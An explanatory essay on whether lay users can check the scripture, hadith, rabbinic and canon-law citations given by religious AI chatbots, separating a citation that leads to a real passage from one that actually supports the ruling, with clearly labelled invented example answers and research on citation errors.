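# Whether lay users can check religious citations in AI answers

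## What a citation in a religious AI answer offers the reader

Religious chatbots are AI systems that answer questions about scripture, worship and religious law. Current ones run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and many cite sources such as a verse of the Qur'an or the Bible, a paragraph of a legal code, or a numbered report about the Prophet Muhammad. Builders commonly present these citations as a way for users to verify the answer. Many users are lay people, with no training in the languages, commentaries or law of the tradition they ask about, and whether they can verify an answer depends on what checking its citations involves.

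Suppose a woman with a dental appointment in Ramadan asks a religious AI system whether a local anaesthetic will break her fast. The system answers that it will not, because an injection is neither food nor drink, and cites Qur'an 2:187 and number 1938 in Sahih al-Bukhari, a collection of hadith (reports of what the Prophet said or did). The verse allows eating and drinking until dawn and then commands fasting until nightfall. The hadith reports that the Prophet underwent cupping, a treatment that draws blood, while fasting. Both passages are real, but neither mentions injections. This exchange is invented, but Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Ansari* that people ask their assistant about anaesthesia while fasting.

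### How the citation gets there

Ansari is an open-source Islamic assistant in the Sunni tradition, online since June 2023. Its first version relied only on a language model with careful instructions. About a year later the team added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches a collection of texts and then writes its answer from what it found. The current version returns exact verse numbers and full hadith references.

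In that version, the model (currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) receives the patient's question, the earlier conversation and a description of four search tools. It either writes an answer or calls one of the tools, which queries an outside search service and returns passages. The model can then search again with different words or in another collection. The software allows up to ten calls per question and no more than three in a row to the same tool. After that, the model must answer from what it has gathered.

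Each tool covers one collection, and the passages arrive with reference data attached:

- the Qur'an, in Arabic and in translation, with verse numbers;
- hadith collections, with the name of the collection, the number of the report and its grade, which is the scholars' rating of its reliability;
- *al-Mawsuah*, an encyclopedia of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence) of about 18,000 pages;
- an encyclopedia of tafsir, or commentary on the Qur'an, arranged by verse.

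The finished answer keeps the reference data attached to the passage, which is the main advantage over an ordinary chatbot. A report's number, such as 1938, comes from a database along with the text, so the model does not have to produce it from memory. Standing instructions also forbid the model to cite a hadith that its searches did not return, or to attribute a view to a scholar without a specific reference.

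The model writes the sentence that precedes each reference, and in the loop Kadous and colleagues describe, no step compares that sentence with the cited passage. The patient's answer could therefore include two genuine references and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Some newer systems, including Fanar-Sadiq, add a verification stage.

The collections the model searches also matter. Across 22,081 conversations, it searched the Qur'an in 51.6%, hadith in 43.8% and the fiqh encyclopedia in 34.1%. It searched the commentary, which explains how scholars have understood a verse, in only 3.2%. Part of the gap may be because the commentary was added last.

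By March 2026 Ansari had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a larger service, part of an Arabic AI platform, that searches more than 51,000 hadith and has processed millions of queries. But the Ansari team has published what its users ask. It sorted a random sample of 10,000 conversations by hand and found that questions of practice are about as common as questions of understanding. People want to know whether they may eat from a shared platter, or what to do about a teenager who has stopped praying. Someone may act on a mistaken answer to a question like that.

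About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. Some of the rest must be replies to greetings and off-topic messages, which need no citation. Kadous and colleagues give no separate figure for rulings (statements of what religious law requires, permits or forbids in a type of case), so a user cannot assume that an answer about what is permitted will include a reference.

The first worry of Ansari's makers is that a general chatbot can invent religious content, such as a hadith. They report that as late as mid-2025, ChatGPT was telling users that washing the knees is a preferred part of the ablution before prayer, which no verse, hadith or school of Islamic law mentions. They therefore want Ansari to assert only what it can ground in an authenticated source, with references "specific enough to verify". A reference to the Qur'an should give the verse, a reference to a hadith should give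 the collection and its number there, and a reference on jurisprudence should give the title of the encyclopedia article.

Other sources state the reader's role more strongly. In *Faith and Algorithms* (MuslimMatters, 2025), Abdus-Sami Hoda, whom the Ansari team thanks in its paper, compares retrieval to an "open-book test" and presents the citations as support for the user's duty to verify. Almuslimplus promises precise references in its rival product, *Islamic AI*, "so you can verify the information yourself". Religious scholars give similar advice. In a 2025 fatwa, Kutty tells Muslims to cross-reference any AI-generated ruling with reputable Islamic sources. These sources all leave the final check to users who asked because they did not know the answer.

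### Educators and authorities

How much a reader feels obliged to check will depend partly on who seems to be answering. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, sorts Islamic systems along five axes: who governs them, what range of texts and topics they cover, whether they present themselves as educators or authorities, how they are built, and which branch of Islam they follow.

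Governments, companies and grassroots projects all run Islamic AI tools. The Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates has a chatbot that answers common questions from a fixed body of approved material, and Saudi authorities have put robots in the Grand Mosque complex that can connect a pilgrim to a human scholar by video. The company behind the prayer app Muslim Pro offers Ask AiDeen, which cites the Qur'an and hadith, but the company does not disclose the underlying model. Ansari belongs to a smaller group of grassroots projects with public code.

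Whether a system claims the authority to issue religious rulings does not depend on who owns it. In Islam, a fatwa is a non-binding legal opinion that a mufti, a scholar qualified to give one, issues to a questioner. Ahmad describes SheikhGPT as a "virtual scholar persona" that issues rulings but discloses little about its sources, and classes Ask AiDeen's guidance as fatwa-style. Most of the systems that emphasise their sources offer education instead. The Russian portal umma.ru, for instance, links every answer from its assistant to original sources and states that the assistant does not issue fatwas. But the same page offers help with whether a mortgage is permissible and invites people to ask "just as you would ask an imam". A user deciding on a mortgage may not distinguish the assistant's answer from a ruling.

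Tone can also mislead users about quality. Ansari's App Store listing describes careful evaluation "to ensure the correctness of its answers", but Ansari's page for programmers states that the assistant "can get things wrong". Lay users are more likely to see the App Store listing.

The range is at least as wide outside Islam, as AP's *From ‘BuddhaBot’ to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* (2026) shows. Magisterium AI, from the Rome-based company Longbeard, draws on two thousand years of Catholic texts. A Kyoto University team trained BuddhaBot on early Buddhist scriptures and so far provides it only on request. At the other end of the range, the company Just Like Me sells video calls with an AI-generated Jesus at $1.99 a minute. It trained the model on the King James Bible and on sermons by preachers it has not identified. Prothom Alo's *দেখতে ধর্মীয় শিক্ষক, বাস্তবে এআই*, a Bengali news report,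 describes an AI-generated Buddhist monk with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. A Buddhist teacher could find no notice on the account that the monk is not real.

A chatbot that shows its sources does better than most, but readers may think the sources prove more than they do.

### Traceable and checkable

A citation is traceable if it leads to a passage that the reader can find. It is checkable for a given reader if that reader can tell whether the passage justifies the ruling when read as the tradition reads it. Unlike traceability, which depends only on the reference, checkability varies with the reader. A mufti might check the dental patient's two citations in a minute, while the patient herself could find both passages and still not know whether they justify the ruling about her injection.

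Builders and commentators tend to conflate tracing a citation with verifying a claim. Kadous and colleagues' phrase "specific enough to verify" describes a standard of traceability, since a verse number only shows the reader where to look. Ahmad likewise recommends that answers be traceable to canonical texts so that users can "independently verify claims", as though verification followed from traceability. GTAF's *Hadith Computational Science in the Age of Large Language Models* separates the two more clearly. Its list of questions for any hadith tool includes where an answer came from and which text, edition or translation lies behind it, and, as a separate item, whether "a scholar or expert" can inspect the reasoning.

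In a comment under the MuslimMatters article, an educator described asking Ansari about a hadith in which God creates Adam sixty cubits tall, which he cited by number in two collections. Nobody in the discussion doubted that the text was in them. According to him, Ansari insisted that the report was authentic and that Muslims could not reject it, and it defended the literal height with remarks about gaps in the fossil record. He thought the usual translation was wrong and that scholars may reinterpret a report that contradicts established fact, though a religious scholar at a school where he had taught had told him there was no consensus for this principle. This is one man's account of one conversation, but in it the reference could only show where the text was, which left the whole disagreement unresolved.

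### Six checks

To verify a cited ruling in full, somebody has to establish six things:

1. The passage exists.
2. The answer quotes it correctly.
3. The source has the standing that the answer gives it.
4. The passage means what the answer takes it to mean.
5. The passage has legal force for this question.
6. The ruling applies to this person.

*Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026), a survey of the field, supports this division. It classifies errors by the level at which they occur, from invented hadith and wrong verse numbers, through opinions credited to the wrong scholar, to unsupported rulings and invalid inferences from genuine evidence. Mouhoub recommends a database lookup for invented hadith and wrong numbers. For real evidence applied to an unrelated case, he recommends an automated test of whether the text implies the claim, plus expert review. Similarly, of the items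 listed above, a lay reader can partly look up existence, wording and standing, but meaning, legal force and personal application require interpretation.

The simplest thing to check is whether a cited passage exists. The patient can open a Qur'an at 2:187 and search a hadith site for the other passage. An exact reference helps because it gives the reader only one place to look. In 2023 Rabbi Josh Fixler of Houston used ChatGPT to produce a sermon that included a quotation attributed to Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist. "As best I can tell, it made up that quote," he told Richter (2026), in *From churches to chatbots*. Even a rabbi stopped short of certainty, because proving that a quotation does not exist means searching everything its supposed author wrote.

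Wording is harder for the patient to check. If she reads no Arabic, she can only compare translations, and she cannot tell which of them has oversimplified a technical term.

A lay reader can only partly check a source's standing by looking it up. Ansari's hadith search returns a grade, such as *sahih* (sound) or *da'if* (weak), but she cannot redo the judgement behind it, which rests on what scholars concluded about each person who passed the report on. She also cannot rely on familiarity, since the saying "Seek knowledge even unto China" is famous but misattributed. That saying was the subject of one of the three queries in a small comparison of chatbots published by ZMO, a research centre in Berlin. A specialist retrieval system did best overall, and the general chatbots gave weak citations.

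Looking up a verse isn't enough to settle what it means. The verse in the patient's answer mentions eating and drinking, which could be a complete list of what breaks a fast or the main examples of something broader. The answer relies on the first reading, but she can't tell from the text whether that reading is right.

The patient also has to judge the legal force of the cited text. The cupping report looks helpful, since it shows the Prophet receiving medical treatment during a fast. But Islamic law has several established schools, and jurists of the Hanbali school hold that cupping does break the fast, based on a different hadith. Even if she sets that aside, someone still has to argue from a treatment that removes blood to one that introduces a drug, and whether that analogy holds is a question of legal method. Mouhoub describes this as a general failure in retrieval systems, where a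 model finds a verse about one situation and uses it to justify a ruling in another "without explaining the juristic bridge". The patient most needs to inspect that reasoning, but a citation gives her only the source. Such reasoning is also hard for AI systems. Ansari answered 64.5% of questions correctly on an outside test of Islamic legal knowledge and reasoning.

Her own circumstances may still change the answer. If the dentist plans a general anaesthetic with a nutrient drip, the reasoning about food and drink may lead to a different ruling. If she is ill, the verses just before 2:187 let her put off the fast and make up the day later, so the injection hardly matters. The test questions in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) also move from the general to the personal, with "What is the ruling on interest (riba)?" directly before "I earn interest income, what should I do?"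 A source can help with the general question, but it doesn't contain the facts of the asker's life, and she may not know which of them a jurist would want to hear. *JaleesBench* (2026), a benchmark by Kadous and two co-authors, includes written guidance that where scholars genuinely dispute a matter, the assistant should acknowledge the disagreement and send the person to a qualified scholar "who can hear their full circumstances".

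## Checking that the passage exists and is quoted correctly

The dental patient can find both passages on a phone in perhaps two minutes because the references are complete. Almost all printed and online Qur'ans number the verses the same way, and her hadith site uses the same numbering as the answer. She can also read both texts in translation.

### Incomplete references

General chatbots often give the reader less information for finding a passage. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, published in July 2026, Muhammad Sajjad Akbar and four colleagues reproduce an answer in which the Prophet teaches that God loves kindness in all matters. The answer credits "Sahih al-Bukhari and Sahih Muslim" but gives no hadith number for either collection. The reader has to search for the report's words, and a hadith site may have "gentleness" where the chatbot wrote "kindness". She will probably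 find a saying this famous after a few attempts, but an obscure report is much harder to find because each collection contains thousands.

Professional editors also struggle with incomplete references. The *Tasnif Style Guide*, a manual for people who prepare books for the Ahmadiyya community, treats "al-Bukhārī" alone as incomplete. It calls for the book and chapter headings and the title or number of the report, and it refers editors who cannot find these details to a central office, an option lay users don't have.

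Akbar and colleagues wrote fifty questions in ten sets of five, and participants in Australia and the United Kingdom put them to any AI system they liked. The results cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI. The conclusions rest on five sets, or 25 questions, because the team received complete responses only for those. The team notes that the British answers to one of these five sets also appear incomplete. Since participants chose their own systems and subscriptions, differences between systems may partly reflect who was using them.

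The authors call missing hadith references "common" in the answers, partial ones such as "Reported in Sahih Muslim" "frequent", and possible invented citations "rare". They give no counts for these labels and do not break them down by type of question. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rate the general quality of the answers at about 4.4 for explaining the Qur'an, 3.0 for explaining hadith and 2.1 for reasoning about fiqh. For completeness of citations, they give Gemini 3.8, Claude 3.2 and ChatGPT 3.0.

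The study's "rare" category covers references that looked authentic but lacked the information needed to trace them. Nobody could check whether these references were invented, so the study gives no rate of fabrication.

It is also unclear who judged the answers. The authors thank fifteen people, including four of themselves, for help with collecting the answers, organising the data and an "independent review" of the results. Three of the five authors work in a school of computer science. Most of the other people thanked have a university affiliation and one is a dentist, but the paper reports no religious training for any of them. This uncertainty hardly affects the finding about incomplete references, because anyone can see that a number is missing. But it makes the fiqh scores less reliable, because the rater has to know the right answer.

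The same team put one question about faith to a chatbot on two phones. One phone returned mainly recognised Islamic sites and hadith collections, while the other returned a mix that included social media and discussion forums. Two people who ask the same question may therefore have different sources to check.

### Numbers that lead to the wrong place

Even a complete reference can be hard to check, because editions of the same collection may number reports differently. The questioner in *I read the following Hadith in an email*, a page on the fatwa site IslamQA.org, had received a report that water used to wash one of the Prophet's garments cured the sick in Medina. The email cited Sahih Muslim 5409, but the questioner had heard that Sahih Muslim ends at about number 3000, which was a sensible reason to suspect a fake. The report is in the collection. One popular edition leaves out repeated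 reports and ends at 3033, while another numbers the repeats.

Users of a hadith app have also had trouble finding hadiths by number. In *Hadith number doesn't match with google search*, offbeat.mm reports finding Sahih Muslim 2664 through Google but not under that number in the app. Another user looked for number 6682 and concluded that chapters were missing. According to GTAF's *Where is the rest of Sahih Muslim?*, nothing is missing, and the totals differ because two earlier scholars counted 7,275 reports with repetitions, while the twentieth-century editor Muhammad Fuad Abdul Baqi counted 3,033 without them.

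Some publishers try to prevent this confusion. IslamQA.info, a separate fatwa site, tells readers that its numbers for Sahih Muslim follow Abdul Baqi. It leaves out volume and page numbers because those vary even more between editions. Academic writers have other conventions. *Hadith Sources*, from the citation guide Isnad Sistemi, has authors cite Muslim's collection by chapter title and number, as in "Tijārāt", 45. Some translators also split one report into two or merged two into one, so the English numbers no longer match the Arabic.

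A failed lookup is therefore weak evidence that the system invented a hadith. If the patient had found a report about inheritance at Bukhari 1938, she would have needed to search the collection for "cupping" before concluding that the system had made the hadith up. The system could still have got the number wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews research on academic references in which models reproduced titles most accurately and often got volume and page numbers wrong. Models may make similar mistakes with hadith numbers when they have no search tool and write them from memory.

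### Passages that do not exist

In Jewish Action's *When Rabbis Meet AI*, Rabbi Yitzi Genack of Pittsburgh recalls asking an AI system to prepare a sheet of sources for a class. It quoted a paragraph from *Iggerot Moshe*, Rabbi Moshe Feinstein's collected answers to questions of Jewish law, and gave its exact location. When Genack checked his copy of the book, he found that the passage did not exist.

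Genack could settle the matter with a single lookup, unlike Rabbi Fixler with his Maimonides quotation, but he also owned the book and could read it. Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, has the Talmud in Hebrew and Aramaic with an English translation, but much of its later legal literature is only in Hebrew. Rabbi Menachem Penner of the Rabbinical Council of America told Jewish Action that AI provides seemingly excellent sources, quoted in the original Hebrew, that often don't exist. To someone who can't read Hebrew, a quotation in the original looks like better evidence but is harder to check.

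Neither rabbi names the model he used, so we can't tell from their stories how often this happens now. In the studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reviews, models invented between 18% and 95% of academic references, depending on the model and how it was asked. Researchers can look up their own references, but they don't always catch the invented ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and preprints, and gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

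Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct measurement for Islamic texts in *IslamicEval 2025*. They asked six fairly small language models 251 questions and told them to cite the Qur'an and hadith. Specialists in Arabic and Islamic studies then marked every quotation as correct or incorrect. ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, did best among those without a search tool, with 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadith correct. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, got fewer than 5% of its verses and about 0.5% of its hadith correct.

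Retrieval reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. A model the team had adapted from Google's Gemma 2 quoted 65% of verses and 38% of hadith correctly by itself, and 82% and 63% with a search tool. Not all of these errors are invented quotations. The competition built on this data counts a wrong vowel mark as a mistake, and the specialists compared hadith with only six major collections, so they could have marked a genuine report from elsewhere as wrong.

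Larger and newer models do better, at least when they only have to recognise a text. *IslamicMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in Arabic, includes separate questions on identifying a verse, naming the collection a hadith comes from, and grading a hadith's authenticity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four OpenAI models, tested between December 2025 and March 2026.

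| Model | Identifying a verse | Identifying a hadith's source | Grading a hadith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.5 | 55.2 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 79.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.4 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

The two later models almost always identify a verse, but they do no better than GPT-4o on authenticity. Choosing the right option from a list is also easier than producing a passage word for word within a long answer, so these scores probably overstate how accurately the models quote.

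*IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested answers about Islamic law and reports a hallucination rate of 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest rate of any model tested. GPT-5 and Grok-4 were below 25%, and a middle group that included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 ranged from about 27% to 38%. The rate covers all invented legal content, so it does not show how many references were false. A reader who looked up every citation might catch only some of the invented content.

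### Comparing the words

Once the patient has found the passage, she has to check whether the answer quotes it correctly. ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025) point out in *TCE at IslamicEval 2025* that one wrong Arabic diacritic (a small mark that can indicate a vowel) may change the meaning entirely. A reader who doesn't know Arabic will not notice the error.

Translations made in good faith can also differ. In Qur'an 5:6, which deals with washing before prayer, some English versions refer to touching women and others to being intimate with them. The schools of Islamic law disagree about whether touching alone requires a new ablution. A reader who finds a different verb on her Qur'an site cannot tell whether the AI system misquoted the verse or used another translation.

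Hadith quotations are harder to check in translation. According to a reference page at UC Merced, hadith translations are often inadequate and sometimes leave out religiously controversial material, and many collections seem to lack a reliable modern critical edition. A quoted sentence missing from a translation may therefore still be in the Arabic.

Some sources have no translation. The encyclopedia of fiqh that Ansari searches is in Arabic, so a user who finds the cited article may be unable to read it. She could ask another chatbot to translate the page, but then her check would depend on the same kind of technology as the answer.

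She may also see no reason to look closely. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a paper on a competition in spotting errors in Arabic answers, describes Islamic questions as particularly challenging because the main answer can be right while the verse number, quotation or attribution is wrong. If the patient's imam has already told her that an injection does not break the fast, reading the same conclusion in the answer will reassure her about the rest of it, including a garbled hadith that she might later repeat to someone else.

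### Reading the grade

The third check is short for the cupping report because Sunni scholars generally accept Bukhari's whole collection as sound. Reports from many other collections are graded individually by scholars, who can examine the same chain of narrators and reach different conclusions. The patient may never learn of a dispute if her site shows only one grade, and she has no way to choose between grades if it shows two.

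"Seek knowledge even unto China" is a good test of this step because hadith scholars reject its attribution to the Prophet or consider it weak, yet a reader can easily find it in print under his name. It would therefore pass the first two checks. Its absence from the canonical collections should make a careful reader suspicious, but is not conclusive, since sound reports also exist outside them.

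In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, the small ZMO comparison, Holm asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat and the specialist system Usul.ai whether the saying was authentic and what its earliest known source was. All four rejected the attribution, but they did not agree on a grade. Le Chat called the saying weak, a term for a report whose transmission is too flawed to rely on. DeepSeek called its chain of transmission very weak or fabricated, and "fabricated" means that somebody made the report up.

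On a scale of 0 to 3, Holm gave Le Chat 0, ChatGPT 1, DeepSeek 2 and Usul.ai 3. All four reached much the same verdict, so the scores differed mostly because of the sources. Le Chat relied on Reddit and blogs. DeepSeek quoted an early source that, according to Holm, does not mention China. ChatGPT cited *Tārīkh Baghdād*, an eleventh-century work by al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, which Holm marked as the wrong book because it is about the history of Baghdad.

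That reason is not conclusive. *Tārīkh Baghdād* consists largely of biographies, and biographies of hadith scholars often include reports the scholars passed on. Settling the point would require searching a long Arabic work for the saying, which a lay user could not do to verify one line of a chatbot's answer. Holm's comparison is also very small, since one person scored one answer per system to each of three questions. But it illustrates how an answer can get the status of a saying right and still cite a poor source.

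### What a program can take over

A program can do much of this comparison faster than a person, and can do it in Arabic. Mubarak and colleagues used their marked answers to set up a three-stage competition. A program had to find the quotations in an answer, decide whether each was correct, and then replace the faulty ones with the genuine text.

The best program for finding quotations scored 90.06% on a measure that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. The best at judging them, by ElKoumy and colleagues, was right 89.82% of the time, while a program that approved every quotation would have scored 70%. The best at correcting faulty quotations scored 68.18%, barely more than the 67.52% a program would have scored by declaring them all beyond repair. That baseline is high because the specialists could supply no valid correction in about two thirds of cases, which suggests that most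 of the faulty quotations in the test were closer to inventions than to copying errors.

ElKoumy and colleagues' program checks a quotation roughly as a careful reader would. It searches the Qur'an or the hadith collections for the most similar passages. A language model then compares the quotation with each passage in turn and stops at the first match. A Qur'an quotation must match word for word, while a hadith quotation may vary slightly, since genuine reports circulate in more than one wording.

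In a trial run with GPT-4o as the judge, the program recognised 98.6% of the correct quotations, but about one in eight of the quotations it approved was wrong. It sometimes accepted text that closely resembled scripture. For a lay user, this is worse than rejecting a correct quotation, because they would see a faulty verse marked as correct. Accuracy also fell from 90% to 87% when the team removed the diacritics, which many people leave out when they type Arabic.

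One remedy is to let the program withhold a verdict on a quotation. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin) combines seven model outputs and does this when the outputs disagree too much. The user then knows which quotations still need a human check, though someone has to do it. A system can also check quotations before the user sees the answer, as Fanar-Sadiq does.

The 2025 competition left out much of what a user needs to check. Programs could ignore verse numbers and the names of narrators, so a correct quotation with the wrong reference would pass. A single specialist marked each answer, and nobody assessed whether the answer as a whole was accurate. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) announced a second edition in June 2026 that also covers the chain of narrators, the claimed source and each citation's relevance to the question. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes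 scripture, is it telling the truth?* explains that an invented verse can sound entirely natural, which makes such errors hard to catch.

A patient lay user can confirm that a cited Qur'anic verse exists, and a program can compare the quoted Arabic with a fixed text of moderate length. Hadith take more persistence, because the user should search by wording as well as by number before deciding that a report is missing. She can read the report's grade but has to take the grader's word for it. A program can help her find the report, but the competition results are not good enough for her to rely on it alone to confirm a citation. She mostly cannot check works of law that exist only in Arabic or Hebrew, and a program can search them only if someone has put the text into a database.

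## Checking that the passage supports the ruling

An unsupported citation can lead to a real passage, quote it correctly and give its grade, but the passage doesn't justify the ruling. Looking up a citation can reveal that it is fabricated, but if it is unsupported, the reader finds a real passage on the right subject and may trust the answer more than before.

A reader needs knowledge from outside the passage to recognise that it doesn't support the ruling. Besides the original language and the commentary, she may need to know of a later or more specific text that changes its effect. She also has to know how the source ranks against others and, where authorities disagreed, whose opinion a school or code adopted. In his survey, Mouhoub sets much the same requirements for AI systems, which have to distinguish quotation from interpretation and identify whether a ruling is universal, specific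 to one school, contested, or dependent on context.

The three short texts below, one each from Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, show how little a reader can tell from the page itself about whether a passage supports a ruling. The texts are real, but the AI answers citing them are invented.

### Qur'an 4:43 and drinking

Suppose someone asks whether a Muslim may have a glass of wine in the evening, after the last prayer of the day, and the system answers yes, citing Qur'an 4:43. That verse tells believers not to approach prayer while intoxicated, until they know what they are saying, and then gives rules for washing before prayer. It doesn't forbid drinking at other times, and a rule against praying drunk would seem unnecessary if nobody could drink at all. A lay reader who opens the verse could reasonably infer that drinking after the last prayer is allowed, so the answer looks well supported.

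A trained reader knows Qur'an 5:90–91, which classes wine and gambling with idolatrous practices as Satan's work, tells believers to avoid them, and ends with the question of whether they will now stop. Muslim scholars read this as a complete ban. They also hold that these verses were revealed after 4:43, which remains a rule about prayer but no longer implies that believers may drink at other times.

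Commentators report that 4:43 came after a companion of the Prophet led a prayer drunk and garbled the recitation, which explains why it mentions only prayer. A report in Abu Dawud's hadith collection gives the order of the verses. Umar, later the second caliph, prayed for a clear ruling on wine. He repeated his prayer after hearing 2:219, which says that wine and gambling carry great sin and some benefit, and again after hearing 4:43. After hearing 5:90–91, he said that he and the other Muslims had stopped drinking.

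The verse numbers do not show the order of revelation. The chapters of the Qur'an run roughly from longest to shortest, and Muslims do not believe that Muhammad received them in that sequence. The later-revealed verse on alcohol also comes later in the book, so a reader who assumed that the last verse in the book always applies would get that ruling right. The same assumption would mislead the reader about two verses on widows in chapter 2. Verse 234 sets a waiting period of four months and ten days, while verse 240 provides for a year's maintenance in the husband's home. Most classical jurists held that the shorter period replaced the year, although it comes six verses earlier.

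The translation also matters, because the Arabic word in 5:90, *khamr*, is "wine" in some English versions and "intoxicants" in others. Early Hanafi jurists used the word only for fermented grape juice and had separate rules for some other drinks. Later Hanafi jurists generally forbade those drinks as well, and the other schools applied *khamr* to anything that intoxicates. If the reader asks about beer and her translation uses "wine", she cannot tell from the verse whether it covers beer.

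Few Muslims would accept the system's answer, because almost all of them know that Islam forbids alcohol. But they know this from their upbringing rather than from the citation. A recent convert might not know it, and most lay Muslims might not know less famous rules.

### Mishnah Berakhot 1:3 and the Shema

Observant Jews recite the Shema, a declaration of faith from Deuteronomy, every morning and evening. A user asks whether he should stand to recite it in the morning. The system answers yes and cites Mishnah Berakhot 1:3, from a collection of rabbinic law compiled around the year 200.

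The passage opens with the House of Shammai, one of two rival schools of early rabbis. They held that people should recline for the evening recital and stand for the morning one, because Deuteronomy has the phrase "when you lie down and when you rise". The House of Hillel took the phrase to mean the times when people go to bed and get up, so people may recite in any position.

A lay reader who opens the citation finds the rule exactly as the system gave it, with a biblical proof attached. He also finds that another group disagreed, but no explicit statement of which view prevailed. At the end of the passage, Rabbi Tarfon recalls lying down on the road to recite the Shema, as the House of Shammai required, and putting himself in danger from robbers. His colleagues reply that he would have deserved his fate for going against the House of Hillel. A careful reader might guess the outcome from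 this exchange, provided the answer cited the whole passage and did not just quote its opening line.

A trained reader would know that Jewish law follows the House of Hillel with few exceptions, a principle that the Babylonian Talmud traces to a heavenly voice. The same voice calls the teachings of both houses the words of the living God, which helps to explain why a book of law preserves opinions that the law rejected. The reader would then check later codes such as the *Shulchan Arukh*, written by Joseph Karo in the sixteenth century. It allows people to recite the Shema while walking, standing, sitting, riding or lying on one side. Its next paragraph says that someone who is sitting and stands up to recite it, in order to be stricter, is a transgressor. A user who stood up because of a genuine citation would therefore be doing what the code condemns.

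### Canon 1203 and cremation

A Catholic family asks whether the Church allows cremation. The AI system says no and cites canon 1203 of the 1917 Code of Canon Law. That canon requires burial for the bodies of the faithful, condemns cremation, and forbids carrying out a dead person's instructions to be cremated. A lay reader who looks it up sees a flat prohibition in an official code, with no competing opinion beside it.

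A trained reader knows that a new code of canon law replaced the old one in 1983. Canon 1176 §3 of the 1983 Code recommends burial but permits cremation, unless the person chose it for reasons contrary to Christian doctrine. The Vatican had already relaxed its ban on cremation in 1963.

A lay reader has a better chance of noticing the problem here than with the other two texts, because the year in the code's title might prompt her to look for a newer one. But if the answer gives only "canon 1203", she won't see the year. In the 1983 Code, canon 1203 is about releasing people from oaths, so a reader who looked there would probably conclude that the system had invented its source, when it was only out of date.

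The current canon can mislead her as well. Canon 1176 doesn't forbid scattering the ashes, so a system could cite it to support scattering them at sea. But a 2016 Vatican instruction forbids this and requires families to lay the ashes to rest in a sacred place, such as a cemetery. The 1983 Code also applies only to the Latin Church, the largest of the churches that make up the Catholic Church. Maronites and Ukrainian Greek Catholics, for example, come under a separate 1990 code, which has its own canon on cremation. The reader would have to know about both the instruction and the code's scope before relying on canon 1176.

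### Real cases that do not support the claim

Secular lawyers face the same problem. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three commercial research tools for American lawyers between March and May 2024. All three tools search legal documents before answering. The researchers then read the answers and the cited sources themselves.

They call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets the source it cites or cites one that does not apply. Their invented example is an answer that correctly affirms the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is either misgrounded or false. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on a third.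 These rates include false statements of every kind, so they do not show how common unsupported citations are.

The individual errors are more useful for comparison with religious law. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. It also described a Missouri ban on camping on state land, citing the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck the ban down. Both errors resemble the cremation answer, but a lawyer who read the cited case would discover the problem, while someone who read Canon 1203 would find no sign that it was replaced in 1983.

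Westlaw's tool made a mistake closer to the one about the Shema. It credited a court with recognising the property rights of players in an online game. The words were in the judgment, but the court was only describing what the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced. In several other answers the tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided.

LexisNexis advertised its tool as delivering "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues say this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. To catch the remaining errors, a user has to open the source, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues, who have lawyers in mind as the users, consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

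American lawyers also have citators, services that flag a case when a later court overrules it. Qur'an sites do not normally put such a flag beside 4:43. But even citators can miss outdated law. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that had described *Casey*. No court had overturned that case, and it still carried a positive symbol.

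Better searching would fix only some of this. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and authority that did not apply contributed to 38%. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause for Westlaw, at 61%, and the tool often misread documents that seemed relevant. The companies have changed their products since 2024, so these rates are out of date. But an AI system that answers religious questions still has to work out which of several genuine texts governs a question, and it can go wrong in the same ways.

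### When qualified readers disagree

A trained reader can say what the law is on alcohol, the Shema and cremation, but on some other questions trained readers draw opposite rulings from the same text. *Sacred or Synthetic?*, by Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, includes one such question in its test of how well AI systems answer according to the four main Sunni schools. When the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia who had sheltered early Muslims, died far away, the Prophet held a funeral prayer for him. The question is whether Muslims today may do the same for someone whose body is elsewhere.

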